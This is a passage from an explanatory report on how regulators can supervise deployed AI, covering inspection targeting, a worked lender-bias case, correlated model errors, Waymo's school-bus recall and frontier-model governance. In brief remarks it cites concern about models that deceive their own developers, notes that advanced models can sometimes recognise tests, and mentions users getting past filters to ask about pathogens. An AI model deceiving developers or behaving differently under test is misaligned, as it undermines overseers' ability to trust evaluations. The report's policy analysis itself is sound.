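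The indicators may have been fine and the inspectors' ratings unreliable, or the two may have measured different things. Griffiths and colleagues couldn't tell which. But some of the weaknesses in the indicators are avoidable. The data covered whole hospital groups, so an excellent site could offset a dangerous one. The regulator also reduced each indicator to three risk levels, and for patient safety 94 per cent of the results were "no evidence of risk". Allen and colleagues recommend using the raw figures for each site and specialty, and testing how well indicators predict problems before relying on them.

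Patients' own accounts did better. For *Predicting inspection outcomes using 'patient voice'*, Griffiths and Leaver collected more than 1.5 million tweets, Facebook posts and online reviews about English hospitals, then used software to discard irrelevant ones and score the rest. The average score on the day an inspection began had a strong, statistically significant relationship with the eventual rating. The article doesn't report how many bad hospitals the scores would have missed, so it is hard to say how much inspection time using them would save. Like complaints, online comments miss harm that people don't notice.

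### Where workplace inspections prevent the most injuries

The American evidence is more encouraging. Each year, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners can inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee. From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces with high injury rates and chose some of them at random for inspection. Because the selection was random, researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones that OSHA did not inspect.

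Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, found that an OSHA inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent, or 2.4 injuries over five years. According to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), they valued this at about $125,000 per inspection, roughly 35 times OSHA's cost. They also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections if it had chosen workplaces differently.

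| How OSHA chooses workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Highest average injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest reduction in injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

The simple average achieves three-quarters of the possible gain. OSHA had relied on injury rates from a single year, two years earlier, and a workplace with one terrible year will often improve without a visit. This is *regression to the mean*, and it can also make a standard unfair. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe an English hospital group that had 37 cases of the infection MRSA one year and 23 the next. The government based the group's targets on the second year. The group then had 40, 41 and 38 cases, and missed its target in three of the next four years, partly because it had been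 lucky in the baseline year.

Some of the machine learning rules predict how many injuries a workplace will have, and others predict how many an inspection would prevent. One workplace may have many injuries that an inspector can't do much about, while another has fewer but would fix its machines after a visit. The distinction made little difference in this case. It could matter more for AI, where a lender may be able to correct a faulty cut-off in a day, while a hospital that rents its model has to wait for the developer to fix it.

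The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, a summary by the same three researchers, puts the potential gain at up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade and nearly $1 billion, while the paper's abstract gives up to $850 million. Both are estimates of what would have happened under the new rules, which OSHA hasn't tested in a trial. Firms might also respond to a rule based on reported injuries by reporting fewer of them.

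OSHA partly addresses this problem with random inspections. National Law Review's *OSHA Issues Updated Guidance* explains that, under its 2025 targeting rules, OSHA also inspects random samples of workplaces that report low injury rates, to check whether the reports are accurate, and of workplaces that failed to report. An AI supervisor could do the same with deployments that report good figures or none. If it audited 100 such deployments at random and found three harmful ones, it would have reason to suspect that its tests had missed harm in about 3 per cent of the rest, although with so few audits the true share could be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

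## Tracing a harm to its cause and correcting it

Suppose the lender's figures raise a signal. In May it approved 50 per cent of applicants from one group. It updated its model in June, and its decision log for July shows an approval rate of only 38 per cent for the group, while approvals for everyone else barely changed. The update is the obvious suspect, but restoring the old model won't help if something else caused the fall. (All the figures in this case are illustrative.)

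### From the signal to the cause

The examiner checks the data first. The July log contains 1,050 applications from the group and 400 approvals. Fifty of the applications are duplicates. When someone reloads the page, the new software creates a duplicate and records it as a refusal. The lender therefore approved 400 of 1,000 people, or 40 per cent.

The next possible cause is a change in who applied. A third of the group's applicants had low incomes in May, and half did in July. In May the lender approved 30 per cent of the low-income applicants and 60 per cent of the others. At those rates it would have approved 45 per cent of July's applicants, so the change in applicants explains five points of the fall.

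The examiner then runs July's 1,000 applications through both versions of the model. The old version approves 450 and the new one 420. Both versions received the same applications, so a change in who applied can't explain this difference. The old version's result also confirms the estimate based on income, which would have been wrong if the applicants had changed in some other important way. If the lender had deleted the old version, the examiner would have had only that cruder estimate.

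To find out why the versions differ, the examiner looks at the applicants they disagree about. The new version refuses 36 people the old one approves, and approves six the old one refuses. Thirty-three of the 36 have no record of rent payments. When the examiner adds a good rent record to those applications and changes nothing else, the new version approves almost all of them. It has been treating a blank record as a missed payment, and people in this group more often live with relatives and pay no rent. The new version could still be right to be stricter, so a reviewer applies the supervisor's affordability test to all 36, and 30 pass.

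That leaves 20 people whom the new version approved but the lender refused. The update added an amber warning to the screen, and some staff treat it as a refusal. A test of the model alone would not have revealed this. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, also describes staff who sometimes overrode the model's output using their own judgement.

| Cause of the fall in approvals | Percentage points |
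|---|---|
| Duplicates recorded as refusals | 1.9 |
| More applicants with low incomes | 5 |
| New version of the model | 3 |
| Staff refusing people the model approved | 2 |
| Total | 11.9 |

### Who can fix it

The lender may not be able to repair the model. Suppose it rents loan software from a vendor, and the software uses a risk model from an upstream company. When the upstream company updated the model, it expected vendors to mark missing rent records as "unknown". The vendor left them blank, as it always had. The lender installed the update without comparing the old and new versions. Any one of the three could have prevented the harm, so each can plausibly blame the others.

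A sector regulator's powers over the three are very uneven. The table shows the position of the FCA in Britain.

| Organisation | What it can correct | The FCA's power over it |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Its cut-off, its staff's instructions and whether it uses the model | Direct, because the FCA authorises and supervises it |
| Software vendor | How the software fills in missing records, and which version it supplies | Usually only through the lender |
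| Upstream company | The model itself, for all its customers | Usually only through the lender |

*The Mills Review* (2026), written for the FCA, notes that firms and their senior managers remain accountable for results even when they don't control how a model behaves. The FCA can therefore hold a lender and its senior managers responsible, but they may be unable to explain what went wrong. The FCA also has some powers over suppliers that the government designates as "critical third parties", but only for systemic issues, and a faulty rent field at a few lenders is unlikely to be one.

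Mills suggests that the FCA ask the government to strengthen those powers and give it direct powers under the digital markets and consumer law that Britain's competition authority enforces. Until then, the FCA can tell lenders to stop using the model. The vendor will probably respond quickly if its largest customers leave, but a small lender has little bargaining power. In the EU, authorities will be able to order corrections from both the provider of a credit-scoring system and the lender that uses it. The European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

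### What an audit of one deployment cannot show

Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10 per cent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they share one model and use it in the same way, the chance is 10 per cent. Among a million qualified applicants, independent mistakes would almost certainly leave nobody rejected by all ten lenders, while the shared model would leave 100,000 people unable to borrow from any of them. An examiner who audits one lender finds a 10 per cent error rate either way. To tell the two situations apart, the supervisor has to follow people from lender to lender or run the same applications through all ten systems.

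*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared commercial systems that recognise spoken commands, facial emotions or the sentiment of a text, with three systems for each task and 11 datasets in all. In every dataset, all three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. In one set of spoken commands, the systems' error rates were 22, 26 and 47 per cent. With independent errors, all three would have failed on about 2.7 per cent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 per cent.

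When a company improved its system, the change did little for the people whom every system had failed. Cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the company's earlier errors, but only about 10 per cent of the errors it corrected. On a set of skin images, dermatologists tended to succeed and fail on the same cases even more than AI models did. But only the models' results overlapped more on darker skin than on lighter skin.

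*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) followed job applicants across employers, using data on 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4 per cent were not recommended for any. Independent decisions at the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent would have rejected about one in 6,000 people from all ten, though people who apply that often may not be typical. The difference arose partly because pymetrics reused each person's game results for up to 330 days.

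Bommasani and colleagues didn't measure whether the games predict performance at work, so some of those rejections may have been correct. They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant passed 52, so nobody was shut out of every job. But applicants would have needed to make 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

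The same data show that a supervisor can't rely only on an audit of the vendor either. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But in about 11 per cent of the positions with enough data, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. New York City's guidance allows a vendor to pool data from several employers for a bias audit, and pooling could hide such positions.

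### Whether different language models make different mistakes

Lenders and employers could try to avoid shared failures by renting language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choices. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the better models of late 2026 may well share more errors than the ones in the study.

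In a simulation, 20 employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the employers chose at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, although some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates.

Studies of forecasting also find that AI models make correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, though some answers may have leaked into the training data. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A hospital that uses a second copy of a model to check the first therefore gains very little protection.

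Some of this overlap may exist only because certain questions are hard for everyone. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the multiple-choice data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the correlation disappeared, and some became slightly negative. But this method estimates difficulty from the models' mistakes, so it treats a mistake that all the models share as a sign that the question is hard. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, they found almost no correlation between those models. The correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models.

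An applicant whom every lender refuses is in the same position whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the lenders share a faulty model, some of them can switch to another. If the cases are hard for every model, switching won't help much and a person should review the applications.

Shared models can also benefit applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, each employer had one vacancy. When all employers used the same model, they made offers to the same people, who could then choose the jobs they liked best. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise focuses on who ultimately gets a job, not on how many employers reject each person. This is reasonable for hiring, because a job that one applicant doesn't get usually goes to another. It works less well for loans, because a lender that wrongly refuses one applicant doesn't have to lend the money to someone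 else.

### The Mills Review's proposal

Mills identifies three risks that arise when many financial firms rely on the same models. A failure at one provider could disrupt all its customers at once. Firms with similar models could make similar decisions, such as withdrawing credit from the same kind of customer. And regulators may not know how many firms depend on a given model. "None of it is visible firm by firm", Mills writes. After a faulty update, for example, each firm might see a change too small to act on, even though the total harm is large.

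The review recommends that the FCA build what Mills calls an "agentic supervisory model". AI agents would sort firms' submissions, check their evidence against the rules and draft requests for information. They would also monitor complaints, prices and customer outcomes across firms in near real time. Agents could prepare regulatory actions, but staff would have to approve them.

Mills acknowledges several difficulties. Firms would have to supply more structured data more often, and small ones might need simpler systems or more time. Closer monitoring could also discourage firms from taking reasonable risks unless the FCA chooses carefully which signals to act on. Staff who approve hundreds of actions prepared by AI may stop checking them properly, as a bank's reviewers can.

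The FCA's agents might also make the same mistakes as the firms' systems. Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade other models overrated those less accurate than itself, especially models from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. If the FCA and a lender built on the same upstream model, the FCA's agents could miss the faults they were meant to find. The FCA can reduce this risk by having its agents count defaults and upheld complaints instead of judging whether the lender's decisions look right.

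### What regulators would have to share

The FCA could compare lenders, but hospitals and employers may use the same upstream model. Suppose an update makes a language model skip the last page of long documents. A hospital's summaries then leave out allergies, a lender's leave out second incomes and an employer's leave out qualifications. Three regulators each receive a few odd complaints, and none has reason to suspect the model.

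To connect the complaints, the regulators would need to use the same name for each upstream model and version, and know when each organisation switched to it. They would also need a common way to describe failures, the total number of decisions, and the number that went wrong. They could share this information without exchanging patients' or borrowers' names.

In the illustrative case, suppose 150 of the 5,000 deployments use one upstream model and the supervisor receives 40 signals in a month. If the signals were unrelated to the model, about one would come from those 150 deployments. Ten signals from them would be strong evidence against the model, unless its customers work in fields that produce more signals anyway. A regulator who saw only three of those ten signals would have a much weaker case.

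Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum brings together the regulators for finance, data protection, competition and communications. It includes no hospital or vehicle regulator, but Mills wants it to consider how to involve other regulators when a problem crosses their fields. The review also proposes a joint plan for AI incidents that affect many firms, which the authorities would practise in exercises. The plan would set out when to escalate a problem, who does what and how the authorities communicate. Regulators would still need legal permission to exchange firms' confidential data, and many firms don't know which version of an upstream model they are using.

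### Choosing a remedy

Remedies differ in how soon they take effect and whom they help. The times in this table are rough estimates.

| Remedy | Speed | Whom it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Hours or days | Future customers in the restricted cases | People lose a service or wait longer for it |
| Rollback | Hours or days, if the firm kept the old version | Future customers of every firm that rolls back | Any faults in the old version return |
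| Recall | Weeks or months | Future users of every product with the fault | The repair may not work |
| Compensation | Months or years | People already harmed, if records identify them | Money can't undo an injury |
| Fines | Often years | Future customers, if firms become more careful | People already harmed usually get nothing |

The lender could first limit the system's use by sending every applicant without a rent record to a member of staff. It could do this as soon as the version comparison pointed to rent records, before anyone knew which company was at fault. It could then restore the old version and retrain the staff who had been treating the amber warning as a refusal. The people already refused would still have no loan. The lender can find them by running its log through the old version, and should offer them a new decision and pay for any losses. A fine makes sense if the lender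 was careless, for example if it had promised to compare versions and didn't. If the fault is upstream, the supervisor also has to contact the model's other customers, because a rollback at one lender doesn't help them.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Responsibility was unusually clear when Waymo's driverless taxis began passing stopped school buses in 2025, because Waymo develops the software, owns the cars and runs the service. The correction still took months and may not have worked.

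Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. An examiner who looked only at the feature would have missed the fault, which appeared only when the feature was combined with the new release.

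Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. The same month, an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to Michigan Public (2025). NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report and opened an investigation in October. The news also led the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its bus cameras, and it found about 20 violations, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*. Much of the evidence therefore came from cameras that Waymo didn't control.

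Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and every affected car had corrected software by 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The Austin school district complained that five violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter reassuring it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have received the update yet.

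The district also asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend the service, saying that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Every car had the update by then, so the filing repaired nothing, but it recorded what Waymo had changed, which NHTSA could later check against results. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

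The violations continued, and the Austin district had counted 23 by late January 2026 (Education Week, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't order recalls, described one in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers may be fair. But better driving software might not have prevented this violation, whereas keeping the cars off the road at school times would have.

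On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That suggests some improvement, but not every violation leads to a citation, and the first known case, in September 2025, did not.

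## Deciding what to inspect for which harm

Waymo knew of no collisions linked to its school-bus fault, so the authorities could learn from the violations and press for a correction. With some AI systems, the first bad result could be a death or a disaster. A supervisor therefore has to decide, for each kind of harm, whether to wait for results, examine the model before use, or do both. Gillis and colleagues compare these options using a small numerical example about a lender.

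### A lender with three loan policies

The lender can choose a risky policy that lends to many people, a conservative one that lends only to very safe borrowers, or an imprecise one that makes needless errors. The results depend on the economy. In the table, the regulator's utility measures how well the result serves the public, and all the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Lender's profit, good economy | Lender's profit, bad economy | Regulator's utility, good economy | Regulator's utility, bad economy |
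|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The lender always earns most from the risky policy. The regulator prefers the risky policy in a good economy but the conservative policy in a bad economy, when many borrowers can't repay.

Before choosing a policy, the lender learns something about the economy from its training data. A quarter of the time the data are discouraging, and the economy is then certain to be bad. Otherwise the data are encouraging, and the economy turns out to be good two times out of three. After encouraging data, the risky policy gives the regulator an average of 3, compared with 2 for the conservative one, so the lender and the regulator both prefer the risky policy, and they disagree only when the data are discouraging.

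With no rule, the lender always chooses the risky policy and the regulator gets 2 on average. Banning the risky policy also gives the regulator 2, because the ban prevents good loans as well as bad ones. A harsh penalty that cuts the lender's profit to −6 after any bad result has the same effect as the ban. After encouraging data, the risky policy would earn the lender an average of only 2, compared with 3 for the conservative policy, so the lender would stop making even the loans the regulator wants.

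The regulator does better if it can check whether the lender's choice was reasonable given its data. If the regulator audits before use, at a cost of *c*, it gets 2.75 − *c*. If it audits only after a bad result, the lender still behaves well because it expects to be caught otherwise. Audits then happen a quarter of the time, when bad luck follows encouraging data, so the regulator gets 2.75 − *c*/4.

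| Rule | Lender's choice | Regulator's utility | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky policy | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harsh penalty for a bad result (profit −6) | Always conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Milder penalty for a bad result (profit 0) | Risky only after encouraging data | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Audit before use | Risky only after encouraging data | 2.75 − *c* | 3.75 |
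| Audit only after a bad result | Risky only after encouraging data | 2.75 − *c*/4 | 3.75 |

Auditing before use is better than having no rule only if the cost *c* is below 0.75, whereas the triggered audit is worthwhile up to a cost of 3. Every triggered audit in this example clears the lender, because the threat has already changed the lender's behaviour. A regulator might stop auditing lenders because they always pass, and then the threat would stop working. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator commits to its policy in advance.

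The paper mentions the milder penalty only briefly, but on its numbers the penalty does surprisingly well. If a bad result cuts the lender's profit to 0, the risky policy still earns 4 on average after encouraging data, more than the 3 from the conservative policy. After discouraging data the risky policy earns nothing, so the lender chooses the conservative one. The regulator gets 2.75 without paying for any audit. But the lender's expected profit is 3.25 instead of 3.75, because there is a one-in-four chance that it chooses reasonably but has bad luck and loses its profit of 2.

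The milder penalty can fail when the data are discouraging but a good economy is still possible. If the chance of a good economy is 40 per cent, the risky policy earns the lender an average of 2.4 and the conservative one 2.2, so the lender chooses the risky policy, although the regulator would prefer the conservative one. A larger penalty would prevent this, but only if the lender has the money to pay it. If the lender can lose no more than its profit, the triggered audit also fails, because the lender avoids the penalty whenever the economy turns out well. An audit before use still works. The regulator also needs to know roughly how much the lender earns from each policy, because too large a penalty brings back the excessive caution.

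### Firms that can't pay and people who don't sue

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compared making people pay for accidents with regulating safety. The better choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue them, and what each approach costs to run. A supervisor therefore has reason to act before harm occurs when those responsible could not pay for all of it or might not be sued.

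Suppose a start-up with €10 million in assets sells a diagnostic tool that has a 1 per cent chance of causing €100 million in injuries. A €500,000 safety test would remove the risk. The expected harm is €1 million, so society would gain more from the test than it costs. But the start-up can lose only its €10 million, so its expected loss is €100,000 and it has no financial reason to run the test. It also has little reason to buy full insurance, because most of the premium would cover harm it would never pay for. The supervisor could require the test or make insurance compulsory, though insurance helps only if the insurer can estimate the risk.

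A rich firm can also avoid paying for much of the harm it causes if few people sue. If one in 20 wrongly refused loan applicants sues, a lender that causes €2 million in losses pays about €100,000. Courts could multiply the damages by 20, but some lenders could not afford that. A supervisor with a good decision log can find the other 19 applicants itself, so the shortage of lawsuits is a weaker reason to inspect lending systems early. It is a stronger reason to inspect a chatbot that gives medical advice, because the log doesn't record what happens after a patient follows bad advice at home.

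*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) presents a theoretical model in which rules set in advance fail to reduce risk by the right amount because the regulator knows too little about it. Liability also fails in the model, because some firms escape lawsuits or can't pay. A lender usually knows its borrowers better than an examiner does, which is a good reason to let the lender choose its method. The supervisor can still inspect in advance where the lender couldn't pay for its mistakes.

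Penalties also give firms a reason to hide harm. In November 2026, officials from President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). But if regulators reduce penalties too much, firms have less reason to be careful. A supervisor could instead fine a firm less if it promptly reports its own fault, but still make it compensate the people harmed.

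### Harm that nobody can undo

Severe harm needs different treatment, as a change to the lender example shows. Suppose the regulator's payoff from the risky policy in a bad economy is −1,000 instead of −1. The lender's profits don't change, so under the milder penalty it still chooses the risky policy after encouraging data. The regulator's average payoff falls from 2.75 to −247, while a ban still gives it 2. The harsh penalty would also keep the lender conservative, but only if the lender had enough money to pay it.

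Frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, could cause harm on this scale. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) are concerned about models that help people make biological weapons, enable large cyberattacks or deceive their own developers. An outcome standard is of little use against a man-made pandemic. Juneja and Sane's conditions for outcome-based regulation include the ability to reverse or compensate for harm, which would clearly be missing, and investigators might never trace the pandemic to a particular model.

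A good safety record also provides very little evidence about the risk of rare disasters. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 per cent confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 per cent. Three years without one would rule out only a yearly risk above about 63 per cent.

Some of the harm could also start before a model has any customers, so regulators can't detect it from customers' results. Dangerous tendencies can develop during training, and a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it.

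This makes inspection before use necessary, even though advanced models can sometimes recognise tests. Outcomes after release still help when they show smaller versions of the same danger. For example, if a developer finds that users keep getting past its filters to ask about pathogens, the authorities should hear about it long before anyone produces a pathogen.

### Outcomes first or inspection first

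Supervisors who check outcomes first can compare thousands of firms by their results and let the firms choose their own methods. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects that outcome-based rules count harms but not benefits. The same abilities that make a model a good tutor for children can make it useful to a criminal, and a developer sued over the crime gets no credit for the tutoring. Leicht also expects it to become unclear who is responsible as AI agents act on vague instructions or serve several users at once. Some harms also have no single source. If smartphones damaged teenagers' mental health, no assessment of one phone or app would have revealed it.

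These are good objections to relying on outcomes for general-purpose AI, Leicht's main subject, but they are much weaker for a loan model. Leicht accepts that comparing outcomes works when a new technology resembles an old one, as with self-driving and human-driven cars. A supervisor can measure a loan model's benefits by comparing its errors with those of the loan officers it replaced. The supervisor can also hold the lender responsible however independently the software acts. Harms spread across society are harder to detect, although comparing results across firms would catch some.

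Leicht would rather regulate what goes into AI, including who controls the data, computing power and models, and accepts that some preventable harms would follow. Faster medical research may justify those harms, but a borrower wrongly refused a loan would suffer one of them and might get none of the benefit.

There is a theoretical argument for inspecting models before use. Gillis and colleagues note that if audits cost nothing and regulators could fully understand every model, a regulator could insist on the policy it prefers. They cite scholars who want firms to show that a model is fair before using it, much as drug companies need approval for a new drug. The main objection is cost, since auditing every deployment in the illustrative case once a year would take 455 examiners.

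Firms would also have to work out which uses need approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a Texas bill, HB 1709, that legislators were seriously considering until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Its definition of a decision was so broad that an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Outcome-based regulation needs definitions too, but a mistake in one does less harm if it only makes a firm report some unnecessary figures.

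A triggered audit combines the two positions, so they are less opposed than they seem. Gillis and colleagues favour judging a firm by what it knew during training, even when a regulator acts only after launch. They see an exception where the training data closely resemble the cases the model later handles, because results then depend less on luck and may be enough to judge the firm.

### Regulating the developer as a company

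Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to large AI developers as companies, whichever models they build. Their sample wording covers developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development, though they present that figure only as an example.

Their main argument is that a rule based on a model's features soon becomes outdated. The main test in SB 1047, a California bill, was whether training a model took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which improved its answers by using more computing time on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and programming but would almost certainly have been below the threshold. A law that instead covered models with dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

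Some risks also lie outside any one model. A foreign government could steal a secret training method, or an employee could sabotage a safety system. A developer could own a capable model that knows little about pathogens and a weaker one that knows a lot, and the danger might come from using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest rules that range from regular reports on new capabilities to the constant oversight that nuclear power plants receive. With regular reports, nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

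A company could try to avoid the rules by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat closely connected companies as one, and that so few firms build frontier models that a sham would be obvious. They have no good answer to the other main objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to models from smaller firms. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient while continuing to regulate the largest developers.

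This approach seems right for a handful of companies whose mistakes could be catastrophic. It helps our supervisor much less, because Ball and Ramakrishnan exclude narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims. A developer with excellent security can still sell a model that a lender uses badly.

### Private regulators with public targets

Another proposal would keep public outcome targets but move most of the inspection to private companies. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments license private regulators and require firms to hire one. The government would set the targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars or a minimum level of access to credit. Each private regulator would choose its own methods and could impose requirements on its clients. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, but any whose clients missed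 the targets would lose its licence.

Hadfield and Clark expect competition among private regulators to attract money and engineers that governments can't. A private regulator might continuously analyse data from cars to spot dangerous driving before a crash, or build software that samples a bank's transactions. The government could then supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator, so the proposal comes partly from the industry it would cover.

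Firms could choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark reply that the government must watch results and be willing to withdraw licences. They cite two cases where oversight was lacking. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee Boeing properly before the 737 MAX crashes. They also acknowledge that competition may fail when only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI.

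Checking the private regulators would still take many examiners. If ten of them each cover 500 of the illustrative deployments and the supervisor audits 50 clients of each, the audits would take 2,000 person-weeks, almost half the supervisor's time. If 1 per cent of a regulator's clients are harmful, the 50 audits would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time. Combining the results of all 500 clients would reveal smaller differences between regulators, but a good average could hide a few very bad clients.

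The proposal also changes for catastrophic harms. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would have experts judge whether a private testing company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model can't be misused. The experts would be judging tests of the model, because nobody can wait for an attack. This is licensed model inspection, although Hadfield and Clark call it an outcome. It may be a good idea, but it has all the limits of model inspection.

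Victor Frimpong of SBS Swiss Business School compared five systems of supervision, including Switzerland's for money laundering and India's for securities. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frimpong on Supervising Artificial Intelligence* (2026), delegation suits limited technical tasks, but a public body should handle tasks that need coercive power. In the illustrative case, a private company could run paired tests on lenders, but the supervisor should decide whether to fine a lender.

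### Four cases

A supervisor can choose where to start by asking how soon harm appears, whether anyone can repair it, and whether the firm could pay.

| | Consumer loans | Hiring tool | Diagnostic device | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When harm appears | Refusals at once, defaults later | Rejections at once, but often in small numbers | Often months or years later | Possibly not until a catastrophe |
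| Whether anyone can repair it | Usually | Partly, since someone else has the job | Often not | No, in the worst cases |
| Whether the firm could pay | Usually | Usually | Sometimes not | No, in the worst cases |
| Where to start | Outcomes | Outcomes pooled by tool, and paired tests | The model | The company and the model |

For consumer loans, the supervisor should check inputs for banned variables, monitor outcomes, and audit the model when there are signs of a problem. This approach is practical because most lenders make many decisions, keep records, and can reconsider applicants they refused. A stress test before use is still worthwhile, because results from a good economy don't show what the model would do in a recession.

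For hiring, the supervisor should pool the results of employers that rent the same tool, and send paired applications to some of those employers in case pooling hides one whose settings exclude a group. It can also audit the tool before any results suggest a problem, because the work is spread over many employers. If 200 employers share the tool, a four-week audit takes only a tenth of a working day per employer.

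Testing a diagnostic device before it is used on patients can save lives. Suppose a device misses 5 per cent of strokes in the manufacturer's tests but 12 per cent on one hospital's older scanners. If the hospital sees 100 stroke patients a year, it would need most of a year to be reasonably sure of the difference, and the device would miss about seven more strokes than expected. Testing the device on 300 confirmed strokes from the hospital's archive would show about 36 misses instead of 15, before any patient depended on it. The hospital would still need to follow results after launch, because old scans can't show whether doctors trust the device too much.

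For a frontier model, the authorities should examine the developer's security and test the model before release, both with and without its filters. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes a national register. Developers would confidentially tell the government how they trained each advanced model, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so the government could quickly stop most sales of it by suspending its registration. Suspension would be faster than a recall, but it wouldn't by itself stop the developer from using the model internally or delete copies people had already downloaded.

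The same frontier model may also draft a bank's letters to customers. The bank's supervisor can rely on outcomes for ordinary mistakes in those letters, as it does for loans, but it should leave the model's catastrophic risks to a national body.

### How American insurance supervisors mix inspections

State insurance regulators in the United States have been trying out a mixed approach. The draft *AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot* (2026) from their umbrella group, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), has four sets of questions that examiners can add to their normal reviews.

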